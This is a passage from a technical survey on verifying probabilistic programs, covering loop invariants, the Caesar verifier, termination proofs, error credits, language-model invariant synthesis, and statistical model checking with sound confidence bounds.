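For the die, let ν assign mass (1/2)ⁿ to having made n throws without finishing. The true starting distribution has all its mass, 1, at n = 0, so ν is at least as large at every n. One more throw keeps a third of the mass unfinished (a 2 or a 4) and raises n by 1. The mass at n + 1 is then (1/3)(1/2)ⁿ, which is two thirds of (1/2)ⁿ⁺¹. So c is 2/3, and the total mass that ever reaches n throws without finishing is at most 3 × (1/2)ⁿ.

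A sixth of that mass finishes on the next throw, so the mass of runs that finish after exactly k throws is at most (1/2)ᵏ. Multiplying by k and adding up gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} k \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k = 2.$$

Dividing by 2/9, the lower bound on Z, proves that the average is at most 9. This bound is finite but far above the true average of 1.5. Diabolo can tighten it by computing the first few passes exactly and using the invariant only for the rest. With 40 passes, it bounded the average to within a millionth of 1.5 in about a tenth of a second.

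Unlike the exact method for loops in the previous section, Diabolo doesn't require the user to supply the invariant. It searches only distributions whose tails eventually shrink by a constant factor, as (1/2)ⁿ does, so it can look for an invariant by solving polynomial inequalities. A numerical solver finds a candidate solution, and Diabolo checks it with exact fractions, so the solver's rounding errors can't make the bound invalid.

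Zaiser and colleagues tried this on 43 programs with loops and found a bound for 37, each within 3 seconds. One program timed out, and for the other five no such bound exists. The method can work only if long runs become exponentially rare, which rules out programs like the pedestrian example, whose average running time is infinite.

The bounds also become much looser as dimensions are added. In a random walk that drifts towards its goal, the average number of steps is exactly 2, and Diabolo's bounds were 1.999 and 2.542. For the two-dimensional version, the bounds were 7.4 and 100 after 80 seconds. In three dimensions, they were 9.4 and 685,000 after nearly five minutes.

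### Polynomials instead of boxes

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Static Posterior Inference of Bayesian Probabilistic Programming via Polynomial Solving*, compute bounds for loops without following each path separately. For the pedestrian, they look for a polynomial h(position, distance) that is at least the expected final weight of someone at that position who has already walked that distance. They only need to check a single pass through the loop, because h is a valid upper bound if its average after one more step never exceeds its value before the step. For Program B, h can be a constant, and the condition is 0.01 + 0.49h ≤ h, which h = 0.0197 satisfies.

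A polynomial fits the true expected weight badly over an unlimited range. On the pedestrian program, the solver at first found only trivial constants. Wang and colleagues therefore stop any walk that passes 5 km, where the density of a 1.1 km reading is at most 2.1 × 10⁻³³⁰, and use that value as the walk's weight. They also split the starting points into short intervals and find a separate polynomial for each. The bounds are comparable to GuBPI's and take two thirds as long to compute. On other programs the method is up to 15 times as fast.

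In models of how species evolve, loops can raise a run's weight above 1 as they repeat. If a loop stops with probability one half and otherwise triples the weight, the total weight still in the loop grows by half with each pass, so Z is infinite. If the loop multiplies the weight by 1.1 instead of tripling it, Z is about 1.11. Wang and colleagues prove a theorem that gives valid bounds for such loops under suitable conditions. On a simplified model of species formation, their bounds matched a simulation with a million samples.

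The number of coefficients limits this method. A polynomial of degree 10 has 66 coefficients for a program with two variables, but about 30 million for one with 20. Wang and colleagues also warn that rounding errors in their numerical solvers may produce unsound bounds. Without an exact check like Diabolo's, this is a serious weakness in a tool meant to give guarantees.

### Safety over a whole run

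The methods above bound the result at the end of a run, but many safety specifications concern the whole run. For example, a robot that must never enter the road violates its specification if it crosses the road, even if it finishes on the pavement.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Omega-regular Properties in Probabilistic Programming*, introduce temporal posterior inference to deal with this. Both the specification φ and the evidence ψ can describe an entire run, even an infinite one, using terms such as "always" and "eventually". The quantity to bound is

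$$P(\varphi \mid \psi) = \frac{P(\varphi \text{ and } \psi)}{P(\psi)}.$$

The tool TPInfer searches for functions called barrier certificates. In the simplest case, the function is never negative, is at least 1 once the run has violated the specification, and never rises on average from one step to the next. If it starts at 0.05, the probability that it ever reaches 1 is at most 0.05, and so is the probability of a violation.

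In one test, TPInfer bounded the probability that a random walk drifting towards its goal never goes beyond position 5, given that it lasts at least four steps. The probability that both happen was at least 0.0948, and the probability that the walk lasts at least four steps was at most 0.1099, so the posterior probability is at least 0.86. In simulations it was about 0.98. The tests covered only five short programs, and bounding a single property took between 17 minutes and 8 hours. More complicated properties require higher-degree polynomials and tracking more steps, and both raise the running time steeply.

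The bounds themselves may also be wrong. Rounding in the solver produced a "certified" lower bound of 0.5077 for a probability that simulation estimated at 0.5. Wang and colleagues reply that the bounds are valid within the solver's precision, but a safety proof needs bounds that hold regardless of rounding error.

A more basic problem is how the method combines bounds. It splits a property into two conditions, such as "this eventually stops happening" and "that keeps happening", and multiplies the bounds on their probabilities. Multiplying is correct for independent events, but the theorem doesn't require independence. Two events that each have probability 1/2 may always occur together or never do, so their joint probability can be anything from 0 to 1/2, while multiplying gives 1/4. Without independence, lower bounds ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ and upper bounds u₁ and u₂ guarantee only that the joint probability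 lies between max(0, ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ − 1) and min(u₁, u₂).

One of the published results also seems to be wrong for the program as printed. A switch starts on with probability 0.3. A loop stops with probability 0.5 before each pass, and each pass flips the switch with probability 0.6. TPInfer bounds the probability that the switch stays on throughout, given that it is on at the end of at least one pass, between 0.26 and 0.71. If the switch always starts on, the true value is 0.40, which is inside that interval. With the random start, the switch stays on through at least one pass with probability 0.3 × 0.125 = 0.0375, and the evidence has probability 0.356. The posterior probability is therefore about 0.105, far below the certified lower bound.

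## How are properties of programs with loops proved?

The tools in the previous section search for a bound automatically, and the search often becomes too slow. Alternatively, someone can propose a bound and use software to check it. Checking can be much easier because, as with the polynomial bounds, it only has to cover a single pass through the loop.

### Working backwards through a program

Dexter Kozen laid the foundations for this method in the 1980s by replacing the true-or-false statements of ordinary program logic with numbers, and Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan later developed it. The user picks a quantity f to measure when the program ends, such as 1 for a crash and 0 for anything else. An expectation transformer, written wp, then gives the expected final value of f for each starting state. Runs that never end or that violate an observation count as 0.

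Batz and colleagues list a rule for each kind of statement. In the table, [φ] is 1 if the condition φ is true and 0 if false.

| Statement | Expected final value of f |
|---|---|
| x := E | f with E in place of x |
| C₁ with probability p, otherwise C₂ | p · wp(C₁, f) + (1 − p) · wp(C₂, f) |
| C₁, then C₂ | wp(C₁, wp(C₂, f)) |
| if φ then C₁, else C₂ | [φ] · wp(C₁, f) + [not φ] · wp(C₂, f) |
| observe φ | [φ] · f |
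| while φ, repeat B | the smallest Y with Y = [φ] · wp(B, Y) + [not φ] · f |

The rule for sequences makes the calculation run backwards. In Program A without its data, the last line turns "1 for a collision" into 0.1 on an icy road and 0.01 on a dry one. The first line then averages these values, giving 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.028.

A loop has no fixed last pass to start from, so its exact value can be hard to compute. To find an upper bound, the user instead proposes a loop invariant I, which assigns a number to every state. If

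$$[\varphi]\cdot \mathrm{wp}(B, I) + [\text{not } \varphi]\cdot f \;\le\; I$$

in every state, then the expected final value of f is at most I. For Program B, let I be 0.02 while the robot is still trying, 1 if it has crashed and 0 if it has delivered. Only the first of these states needs any calculation:

$$0.01 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 + 0.49 \times 0.02 = 0.0198 \le 0.02.$$

This one inequality proves that the crash probability is at most 0.02. Let pₙ be the probability of a crash within n attempts. Then p₀ = 0 and pₙ₊₁ = 0.01 + 0.49pₙ. If pₙ is at most 0.02, then pₙ₊₁ is at most 0.0198, so pₙ never exceeds 0.02. The crash probability is the limit of pₙ, so it is also at most 0.02.

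A guess of 0.019 fails the check because 0.01 + 0.49 × 0.019 is about 0.0193, which is larger than the guess. This guess is too low, but in other programs a true bound can also fail if I leaves out something that affects later passes through the loop.

### Lower bounds need more care

A specification may also require a good outcome to be likely, which calls for a lower bound on its probability. Reversing the inequality does not give a sound rule for lower bounds. The reversed rule would accept any I that never falls on average. For a robot that always retries and so never delivers anything, the condition becomes I ≤ I, which I = 1 satisfies, and the rule would wrongly conclude that delivery is certain.

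The reversed rule is valid if the loop stops with probability 1 and I has an upper limit. For Program B's deliveries, let I be 0.98 while the robot is trying. The check is 0.5 + 0.49 × 0.98 = 0.9802, which is at least 0.98. Applying it n times gives

$$0.98 \;\le\; P(\text{delivered within } n \text{ attempts}) + 0.98 \times 0.49^n.$$

The last term vanishes as n grows, so the robot delivers with probability at least 0.98.

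If I has no upper limit, the rule can fail even for a loop that is certain to stop. Suppose a gambler starts with £1 and bets everything on a fair coin until the money is gone. Each bet leaves the average wealth at £1, so the current wealth, used as I, passes the reversed check, but the gambler ends up with nothing with probability 1. The optional stopping theorem, a standard result about fair games, gives conditions under which the rule is still safe when I has no upper limit.

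### Observations and runs that never end

The rule for `observe` removes failed runs but doesn't rescale the others. The conditional expected value is therefore a ratio, in which Batz and colleagues divide by the probability that no observation ever fails:

$$\mathrm{cwp}(C, f) = \frac{\mathrm{wp}(C, f)}{\mathrm{wlp}(C, 1)}.$$

The transformer wlp works like wp for quantities between 0 and 1, except that it adds the probability of running forever. An upper bound on the ratio needs an upper bound on the numerator and a lower bound on the denominator. Invariants can supply both, because the reversed rule is valid for wlp without side conditions.

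The resulting bound can still be useless. One of Batz and colleagues' examples adds up M random numbers between 0 and 1 and observes that each is at most one half. The true average total is M/4, but the proved bound is 1.5M/(8 × 0.5ᴹ). For ten numbers the bound is 1,920, although their total can't exceed 5. The denominator halves with every observation, while the numerator's invariant doesn't account for the observations still to come. Using 0.5ᵏ(x + k/4) for the numerator, where x is the total so far and k is the number of draws left, would give exactly M/4.

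An upper bound on wp can miss failures in programs that may run forever. For example, a robot that circles a car park forever, knocking people over, never finishes, so its probability of finishing in a "crashed" state is 0. The robot would therefore satisfy any upper limit on that probability. To rule it out, an engineer has to prove that the program stops, or write a specification that covers the whole run.

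The ratio can also be undefined. Suppose a robot patrols forever, and every minute the program observes that no alarm has sounded, which has probability 0.999 each time. The probability that the patrol ends and the probability that no alarm ever sounds are both 0, so the ratio is 0/0.

### Proving that a loop stops

A program can stop with probability 1, which is called almost-sure termination, and still have an infinite average running time. Suppose a robot starts one step from home and is equally likely to move one step closer or further away each time. Let h be the probability that it ever gets home. From two steps away, it has to make a net gain of one step twice, which has probability h², so h = ½ + ½h², whose only solution is 1. The same argument gives an average time of T = 1 + ½ × 2T = 1 + T, which no finite number satisfies. About 8% of these robots are still not home after 100 steps,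 and 0.8% after 10,000. The robot therefore meets a specification that it eventually gets home, but not one that caps its average energy use.

The usual way to prove that a program takes a finite number of steps on average is to find a ranking supermartingale, a function of the program's state that is never negative and falls on average by at least some fixed amount at every step until the program stops. For Program B, the function can be 2 while the robot is trying and 0 afterwards. Its average after one attempt is 0.49 × 2 = 0.98, so it falls by 1.02 on average. The average number of attempts is therefore at most 2/1.02, or about 1.96. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) lists related certificates for proving that a system stays safe or that it reaches a goal while avoiding danger. Engineers can train neural networks to provide some of these certificates.

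The wandering robot can't have a ranking supermartingale, because its average running time is infinite. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana (2024), in *Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination*, give a rule that covers such cases. It uses two functions:

- V is never negative and does not rise on average at any step.
- U is a whole number that measures the distance to the end. Among the states where V is below any given level, U must have an upper limit and at least some fixed chance of falling at each random step.

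For the wandering robot, both can be the distance from home. If the robot always stays within 100 steps of home, then with probability 1 it eventually makes enough homeward moves in a row to arrive. Since V does not rise on average, a robot that starts one step away has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever getting 100 steps away. The probability that it never gets home is therefore at most 1/100. The same argument with larger distances shows that this probability is smaller than any positive number, so it is 0.

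Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana also prove that their rule is complete for programs with discrete random choices. Whenever such a program stops with probability 1, there are functions that meet the rule's conditions, and arithmetic formulas can describe them. They say this settles a question that had been open for 40 years. It is not yet known whether a similar result holds for continuous distributions.

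Completeness doesn't make V easy to find. For a robot that wanders on a two-dimensional grid, Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana propose

$$V = \sqrt{\ln(1 + \text{distance from home})}.$$

The robot starts at (1, 1), where V is 0.939, but the average of V over its four possible next positions is 0.958. V therefore rises on average at the first step, and the proof fails as printed. The earlier theorem that the proof builds on covers only positions far enough from home. The conclusion is still right, since mathematicians have long known that this robot gets home with probability 1, and a correct V therefore exists by the completeness theorem.

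No algorithm can decide for every probabilistic program whether it terminates almost surely, meaning with probability 1. The halting problem for ordinary programs is also undecidable, but anyone can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does. Almost-sure termination is harder to confirm because, for every ε above 0, there must be a number of steps within which the program stops with probability at least 1 − ε, and no finite experiment covers every ε. The problem is Π⁰₂-complete, so even a machine that could solve the halting problem couldn't always solve this one. If a program also leaves some decisions open, proving that its average running time is finite for every way of making them is harder still. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana showed that this problem is Π¹₁-complete, so no formula of first-order arithmetic can express it.

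Upper bounds on wp are somewhat easier. Batz and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of programs, an algorithm can eventually refute any false bound by unrolling the loops enough times. But no algorithm can confirm every true bound.

### The Caesar verifier

Checking an invariant by hand invites mistakes like the one in the grid example. Caesar is an open-source tool that automates the check, and Schröer, Batz and colleagues (2026), in *Caesar*, describe its state after five years of development. Its input language, HeyVL, combines the program with the specification and the invariants. Program B looks roughly like this:

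```
@wp coproc delivery() -> (crashed: Bool)
    pre 0.02
    post [crashed]
{
    var trying: Bool = true
    crashed = false
    @invariant(ite(trying, 0.02, [crashed]))
    while trying {
        var stop: Bool = flip(0.51)
        if stop {
            trying = false
            crashed = flip(1/51)
        } else {}
    }
}
```

The keyword `coproc` makes Caesar verify an upper bound. The bound follows `pre`, and the quantity to measure follows `post`. The invariant is 0.02 while the robot is trying, and afterwards it is 1 if the robot crashed and 0 if it didn't.

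Caesar works backwards through the code and produces a formula that is true if the invariant passes. It sends this formula to Z3, a solver that searches for values that would make it false. If Z3 shows that there are none, Caesar has verified the bound. Otherwise, Caesar shows a counterexample or reports that Z3 could not decide. Caesar also warns about unsound combinations, such as using the simple invariant rule for a lower bound on wp. For programs with finitely many states, it can call the model checker Storm instead.

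Caesar can verify bounds that contain variables. For example, suppose a protocol sends n packets over a channel that loses 1% of messages, and gives up if any packet fails k times in a row. Caesar verifies that the probability of giving up is at most 1 − (1 − 0.01ᵏ)ⁿ, which is about 0.001 when k = 3 and n = 1,000. A model checker would usually need a separate calculation for each choice of k and n.

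Schröer and colleagues report no new benchmark results, because the field has no standard set of test problems. In their earlier tests, most checks were almost instant. They expect machine-learning programs to be difficult because these rely heavily on continuous distributions. *Highly Incremental* (2026) used Caesar unmodified, with the same invariant rule, to verify bounds on expected rewards.

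For continuous distributions, Batz and colleagues use Riemann sums. Much as GuBPI does, they split the range of each random number into N equal slices and use the highest value in each slice for an upper bound. Z3 only has to confirm that no point in the slice violates the bound, so it doesn't have to find the highest value.

Their main example throws M darts at random at a square and counts those that land inside a quarter circle. The average count is πM/4, or about 0.785M. With 8 slices for each coordinate, Caesar verified an upper bound of 0.875M in 0.4 seconds. With 16 slices, it verified 0.837M in 10 seconds, but with 32 it timed out after three minutes. Unlike GuBPI's boxes, the slices only have to cover a single throw, and the proof holds for any number of darts.

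More slices don't always give a better bound. Batz and colleagues describe a program that draws a random real number and then searches for a fraction equal to it. The number is irrational with probability 1, so the program stops with probability 0. But every slice contains some fractions, so the upper bound on the probability of stopping is 1 however many slices are used. The method also directly supports only uniform distributions, and Z3 isn't guaranteed to return an answer for bell curves, which are common in sensor models.

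### Programs that act on their own beliefs

A robot that can't see ice has to act on its estimate of the risk. *Programming and Reasoning in Partially Observable Probabilistic Environments* (Gürtler and Kaminski, 2025) presents pBLIMP, a language for programs that track such estimates and base decisions on them.

In their example, a patient is sick with probability 0.9. Each dose of medicine cures a sick patient with probability 0.25, and after each dose the doctor runs a test that is right 95% of the time. The doctor continues treatment until the probability of sickness is at most q. After one dose, this probability is 0.675. A negative test lowers it to about 0.099, and a positive one raises it to about 0.975. If q is 0.1, treatment stops after the first dose if the test is negative.

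A pBLIMP program branches over every possible test result, whereas in most probabilistic languages the user supplies one particular result. A proof about a pBLIMP program therefore covers all the sequences of tests that might occur. Gürtler and Kaminski extend the wp rules to such programs and use a loop invariant to prove that the probability of discharging a sick patient never exceeds q. They also forbid ordinary `if` statements from checking hidden variables, because otherwise a program could "guess" a hidden coin toss correctly every time.

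The proof uses the same numbers for the patient's true condition and for the doctor's beliefs. If the medicine really cured only 10% of sick patients per dose, about 18% of those sent home after the first test would still be sick.

### Error credits

The wp rules in this section don't cover programs that pass functions as values or share memory between their parts. Separation logic is a way to reason about such programs by tracking which part of the code controls which piece of memory. Iris is a widely used framework for building separation logics. Eris, which is built on Iris, adds probability in the form of error credits.

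*Elton* (Li, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) explains that a credit of ε allows a proof to ignore bad outcomes with a total probability of ε. Credits can be split and added. At a random choice, the prover may give each outcome a different credit, as long as the average credit is no more than the credit available. If an outcome receives a credit of 1, the proof can ignore it.

For Program B, the prover starts with a credit of 0.02 and assigns a credit of 1 to a crash, 0.02 to a retry and 0 to a delivery. The average is 0.01 × 1 + 0.49 × 0.02 = 0.0198, which is allowed because it does not exceed the starting credit. After a retry, the credit is 0.02 again, so the same argument repeats. This is the same inequality that proved the bound with wp.

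Elton extends error credits to programs that run unknown code. Suppose an adversary tries to guess a secret number between 1 and 100. If the program draws the secret after the guess, a credit of 0.01 is enough to rule out the one matching number. If it draws the secret first, the guess is still right with probability at most 0.01, but Eris's rules alone don't seem able to prove it, because the prover doesn't yet know which number to rule out. Elton postpones the draw until its value is needed, so the first argument works again. A verifier for an AI system faces a similar problem when nobody understands how the system chooses its actions. However, Elton's proofs require that the unknown code have access only to what the program gives it.

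Li and colleagues checked all their proofs in Rocq. *Iris in Lean* (de Medeiros, Soeser and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds nearly all of Iris's core in Lean and uses it for a new probabilistic logic. Proofs in this version can use Mathlib's roughly 2.5 million lines of formal mathematics.

### Finding the invariants

Caesar's users must supply invariants, but other software can search for them. *Generating Functions Meet Occupation Measures* (2026) presents an automatic method for probabilistic loops that does not use AI. In 2023, Bao, Trivedi and colleagues treated the search as a regression problem, training a model on data to predict the average final value for each starting state.

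Language models have already produced invariants for ordinary programs. *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 866 problems. Its system passes each suggested invariant straight to a verifier, which checks whether the invariant helps to prove the desired property. The system outperformed earlier verifiers based on language models. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* presents LORIS, a tool tested mainly on 460 C programs. When an invariant fails, one language model writes out its reasoning step by step, another translates the steps into logic, and an automatic check finds the faulty step for the first model to correct.

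AI systems can also write much longer proofs. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote a machine-checked proof that one stage of a compiler preserves the meaning of programs that stop. The researchers gave high-level guidance and reviewed the result, but rarely had to help with the reasoning.

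None of these three results involves probabilistic programs, and Schröer and colleagues still list invariant discovery with language models as future work for Caesar. The gap is probably due more to how few people work on probabilistic verification than to the limits of current models. A model that suggested 0.019 for Program B would do no harm, because Caesar would reject that value and the model could then try 0.02.

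## What does running a model many times guarantee?

A verifier can run the world model many times, count how often the robot breaks its specification, and report that fraction with a margin of error. This method, called statistical model checking, doesn't require an invariant. It works on programs far too large for exact model checking because it only follows one run at a time. The AI system inside the simulation can also be a black box.

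### From runs to a bound

The specification is usually a temporal property, which describes how a run unfolds over time. Jegourel, Legay and colleagues (2015) describe a typical logic for such properties in *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers*. Its operators have time limits, so a property can require that a condition holds throughout the next k steps (for example, "the robot stays off the road for 1,000 steps") or at some point within k steps. A finite run is enough to check such a property, so each run gives a yes or no.

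Let p be the true probability of a violation and p̂ the fraction of violations in n independent runs. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that p̂ is off by ε or more:

$$P(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

To keep this chance below δ, we set the right-hand side to at most δ and solve for n:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Keeping the error within 0.01 at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) takes 18,445 runs, however large the program is. Keeping it within 0.001 takes 100 times as many, about 1.84 million. Increasing confidence takes far fewer extra runs than increasing precision. For an error of 0.01, lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a billion raises the number of runs only to about 107,000.

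In Program A without its data, a robot that always crosses has a collision probability of 0.028, which is above the cap of 0.02. An error of 0.01 is too large to establish this, because the interval would run from about 0.018 to 0.038 and include the cap. With an error of 0.005, which takes 73,778 runs, the verifier can reject the robot.

Hoeffding's inequality requires more runs than necessary for yes-or-no outcomes. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses the exact distribution of the number of violations. It requires at most 9,701 runs, compared with 18,445 for Hoeffding's inequality, and far fewer when p is close to 0 or 1.

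The saving matters most for claims about very small risks. If a robot's failure probability is p, all n runs succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To certify that p is below one in a million at 95% confidence, a clean record has to be at most 5% likely for any robot that is riskier than that:

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{10^{-6}} \approx 3 \text{ million}.$$

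The verifier therefore needs about 3 million runs without a failure. In a less strict example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a self-driving car that completes a million miles safely "probably" has a failure rate below one per million miles. A car with a failure rate of exactly one per million miles would still have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without failing, so the confidence is only 63%.

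Many tools produce intervals that contain the true average less often than their stated confidence level. The usual interval assumes that averages follow a bell curve and estimates the curve's width from the data. Suppose a crash has probability 0.001 and the tool makes 500 runs. With probability 0.61, no run crashes and the interval contains only 0. In a similar test with a rare but large cost, Budde and colleagues found that a nominal 95% interval contained the true average only about 39% of the time.

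Budde and colleagues also surveyed the default methods of existing tools. Of the ten that let users choose the error in advance, only two used a provably sound method. PRISM, which also does exact model checking, relied on the bell-curve assumption. UPPAAL SMC, a tool for systems with real-time clocks, used Clopper-Pearson correctly when the user fixed the number of runs, but not when the tool determined when to stop. They updated a third tool, modes, to calculate the number of runs in advance from the Clopper-Pearson interval.

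### When to stop

Continuing to simulate until the result looks good breaks the guarantee. Suppose an engineer plans to accept a robot if it completes 3 million runs without a crash, but one run crashes. A fixed plan of 4.74 million runs with at most one crash would also justify the one-in-a-million claim, so the engineer continues to 4.74 million and accepts the robot if there is no second crash. If the robot's risk is exactly one in a million, either plan alone would accept it 5% of the time, but combining them this way raises that to 7.6%.

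Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, found this mistake in most earlier work on their problem, where it invalidates the correctness proofs. They instead use confidence sequences, which give an interval after every sample. The intervals are wide enough that, with the stated confidence, every one of them contains the true value, so the user may stop at any time. Their tool still needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best, partly because the older methods used samples so inefficiently.

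If an engineer only needs to know whether the risk exceeds a cap, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test from the 1940s is often much faster. For a cap of 0.02, the engineer might compare a risk of 0.015 with one of 0.025. The score starts at 1. Each collision multiplies it by 0.025/0.015, or about 1.67, and each safe run multiplies it by 0.975/0.985, or about 0.99. The test rejects the robot if the score reaches 20 and accepts it if the score falls to 1/20.

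If the true risk is 0.015, the score stays the same on average, so the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. Barrier certificates rely on the same argument. The test would need about 700 runs on average to decide on either the robot that always crosses (risk 0.028) or the one that waits after a warning (0.0112). For a robot whose risk is between 0.015 and 0.025, the test may return either result. A cautious engineer would compare 0.01 with 0.02, so that a robot above the cap passes at most 5% of the time.

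### Rare failures

Estimating a probability of one in a million to within 10%, at 95% confidence, takes about 380 million plain runs. Two families of methods reduce this number by making failures more common in the simulation.

Importance splitting divides the route to failure into stages. Jegourel and colleagues illustrate it with a neutron that has to pass through a thick shield. Suppose we divide the shield into six layers, and a neutron that enters a layer gets through it with probability 0.1. The simulator runs many neutrons through the first layer, starts new runs from the states of those that got through, and repeats this for each layer. Multiplying the fractions that got through each layer gives an estimate of the probability of passing the whole shield, which is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. In the ideal case, about 21,000 runs per layer, or roughly 125,000 in all, give the same 10%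 precision.

The user has to define stages that bring a run closer to failure. Distance works for a shield, but *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) gives the example of an alarm that breaks after the inspection that would have caught the fault and before the emergency it should announce. The danger there depends on timing, so a score that ignores time would miss it. The confidence intervals that Jegourel and colleagues use also rely on the bell-curve assumption, so they aren't sound for every finite number of runs.

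Importance sampling changes the probabilities in the program so that failures happen more often. It then multiplies each run's result by the ratio of the run's original probability to its new one, which makes the estimate correct on average. But if the new probabilities are a bad choice, the estimate can be far too low and still look precise.

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a system with two ways to fail. Suppose gusts push a car sideways by an amount that follows a standard bell curve. The car leaves the road if the push is at least 4 to the right or at least 3 to the left. The true probability of leaving the road is about 0.00138, nearly all of it from pushes to the left. An engineer who has thought only of the right side centres the simulated pushes on 4. After 10,000 runs, the estimate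 is about 0.000032, which is 44 times too low, even though its apparent standard error is 2%.

The output shows no sign of the mistake. A simulated gust now pushes the car off the left side only about once in 800 billion runs. If that happened, the run would have a weight of at least 485 million and the estimate would jump. Plain simulation would have done better here, with about 14 failures in 10,000 runs.

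Arief and colleagues address this by training a neural network to mark out a region that contains every failure, then sampling around all the most likely ways into it. This gives an upper bound on the risk, up to a chosen error. The guarantee requires that any input more extreme than a failing one also fails. That is plausible for gusts of wind, but harder to justify for an AI system with unknown flaws.

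### Conditioning on data

If a program observes data and the verifier discards the runs that don't match, Hoeffding's inequality still applies to the rest, because they are independent draws from the posterior. But only a fraction Z of runs match, so the verifier needs about 1/Z times as many. For Program A, where Z is 0.24, getting 18,445 usable runs takes about 77,000 runs.

With more data, 1/Z can become enormous. *How long, O Bayesian network, will I sample thee?* (Batz, Kaminski and colleagues, 2018) presents an automatic way to calculate the average time needed to get one usable run. For some real Bayesian networks, this time exceeded 10¹⁸ steps, although exact inference on them was feasible.

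The alternative is to keep every run and use its weight. The estimate of the posterior probability is then a ratio:

$$\hat p = \frac{\sum_i \text{weight}_i \cdot [\text{run } i \text{ fails}]}{\sum_i \text{weight}_i}.$$

Hoeffding's inequality covers averages of independent quantities with known limits, and this ratio isn't one. If no weight can exceed M, we can still bound the failing and non-failing mass separately and combine them with the formula used for guaranteed bounds. The number of runs is then

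$$n \ge \frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac{M}{Z}\right)^2.$$

For Program A, with M = 0.8, this gives about 243,000 runs, three times as many as discarding would need. If the weights have no upper limit, the formula does not apply. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) notes that earlier general analyses of such ratios for finite samples relied on assumptions about the weights' moments, such as their variance. A verifier would have to prove that those assumptions hold for each program.

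*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that weighting typically requires roughly e^D runs, where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the posterior is from the distribution that the runs come from. For the hundred independent sensor warnings considered earlier, each now from a separate road, discarding runs would take about 10⁶² attempts per usable run. Weighting would take around 10²² runs, which is far fewer but still impractical.

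A common check, which declares success once the estimated variance is small, is provably unreliable. For any threshold, there is a fixed number of runs by which the check will probably have passed, even on problems that need far more runs. It can pass too early because the few runs with large weights, which would reveal the error, haven't appeared yet.

### Endless runs and open choices

A simulator has to stop each run at some point. In Program B, counting unfinished runs as crashes keeps the upper bound valid, as it did for guaranteed bounds. But a robot that operates indefinitely could take a million safe steps and still have a one-in-a-billion risk of crashing at each step, and that risk would make an eventual crash certain. Kueffner and colleagues point out that no finite sample can settle such questions without further assumptions, such as a known minimum for all nonzero probabilities.

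Averages have a similar problem. A one-in-a-million accident that costs £1 billion adds £1,000 to the average cost, and 10,000 runs would almost certainly miss it. Budde and colleagues explain that no statistical method can give an upper bound on the average if the cost has no known limit. They prove that, in theory, limits on a finite model's size, probabilities and costs are enough to give such a bound. But for one example with five states, the required cut-off was hundreds of millions of steps.

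A simulator also has to make every decision that the model leaves open. Suppose an adversary makes 20 yes-or-no choices and exactly one sequence causes a crash. If the simulator makes these choices at random, the probability of a crash is about one in a million, but an adversary who knows the sequence can cause a crash every time. Some tools sample whole strategies and simulate each one, as *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes* describes. The amount of computation this takes depends on what share of strategies is close to the worst.

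A search like the one in *Smart Sampling* (2014) can show that a dangerous strategy exists, but finding none doesn't prove that all strategies are safe. Kueffner and colleagues instead estimate the probabilities of each action's outcomes and calculate the worst case from those estimates. Their method requires a finite model whose possible transitions are known.

### A neural driving policy in simulation

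Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, tested a neural network that drives a simulated car. They described the roads in Scenic and used four building blocks: a straight road, a curve, an intersection and a roundabout. One specification was that the car must never stay below a slow speed for more than three steps in a row. On a straight road followed by a roundabout and a curve, the car met it in 43.1% of 1,000 runs. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error is at most 4.3 percentage points at 95% confidence. (Nobody had trained the network to meet these specifications.)

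The team wanted to avoid simulating every combination of roads, so they simulated each block separately and used importance sampling to adjust for the state in which the car leaves one block and enters the next. For the same route, this gave 47.4%. In 15 minutes the method produced on average 14.6 times as many runs as simulating whole routes, partly because it simulated the blocks in parallel. With the same total computing time, the two methods were about equally accurate, but the runs for each block can be reused on new routes.

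The adjustment sometimes failed. For a specification about sustained steering on a shuffled route, it gave an estimate of 42.6%, compared with 31.0% from simulating whole routes. Pomalapally and colleagues attribute this to cars entering blocks in states that the separate simulations had rarely covered. The adjustment also relies on a density estimate that is guaranteed to be correct only in the limit, so the Hoeffding bound on the whole-route figures doesn't apply to the combined ones.

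### What the confidence covers

A sound statistical bound most closely matches level 8 on the verifier scale, but level 8 also includes a search guided by the system's internal states, and plain simulation treats the system as a black box. The bound falls short of level 9 because it holds only with 95% confidence. This gap seems minor in practice, because increasing the number of clean runs from 3 million to about 21 million would reduce the chance of error from 5% to one in a billion when certifying a risk below one in a million.

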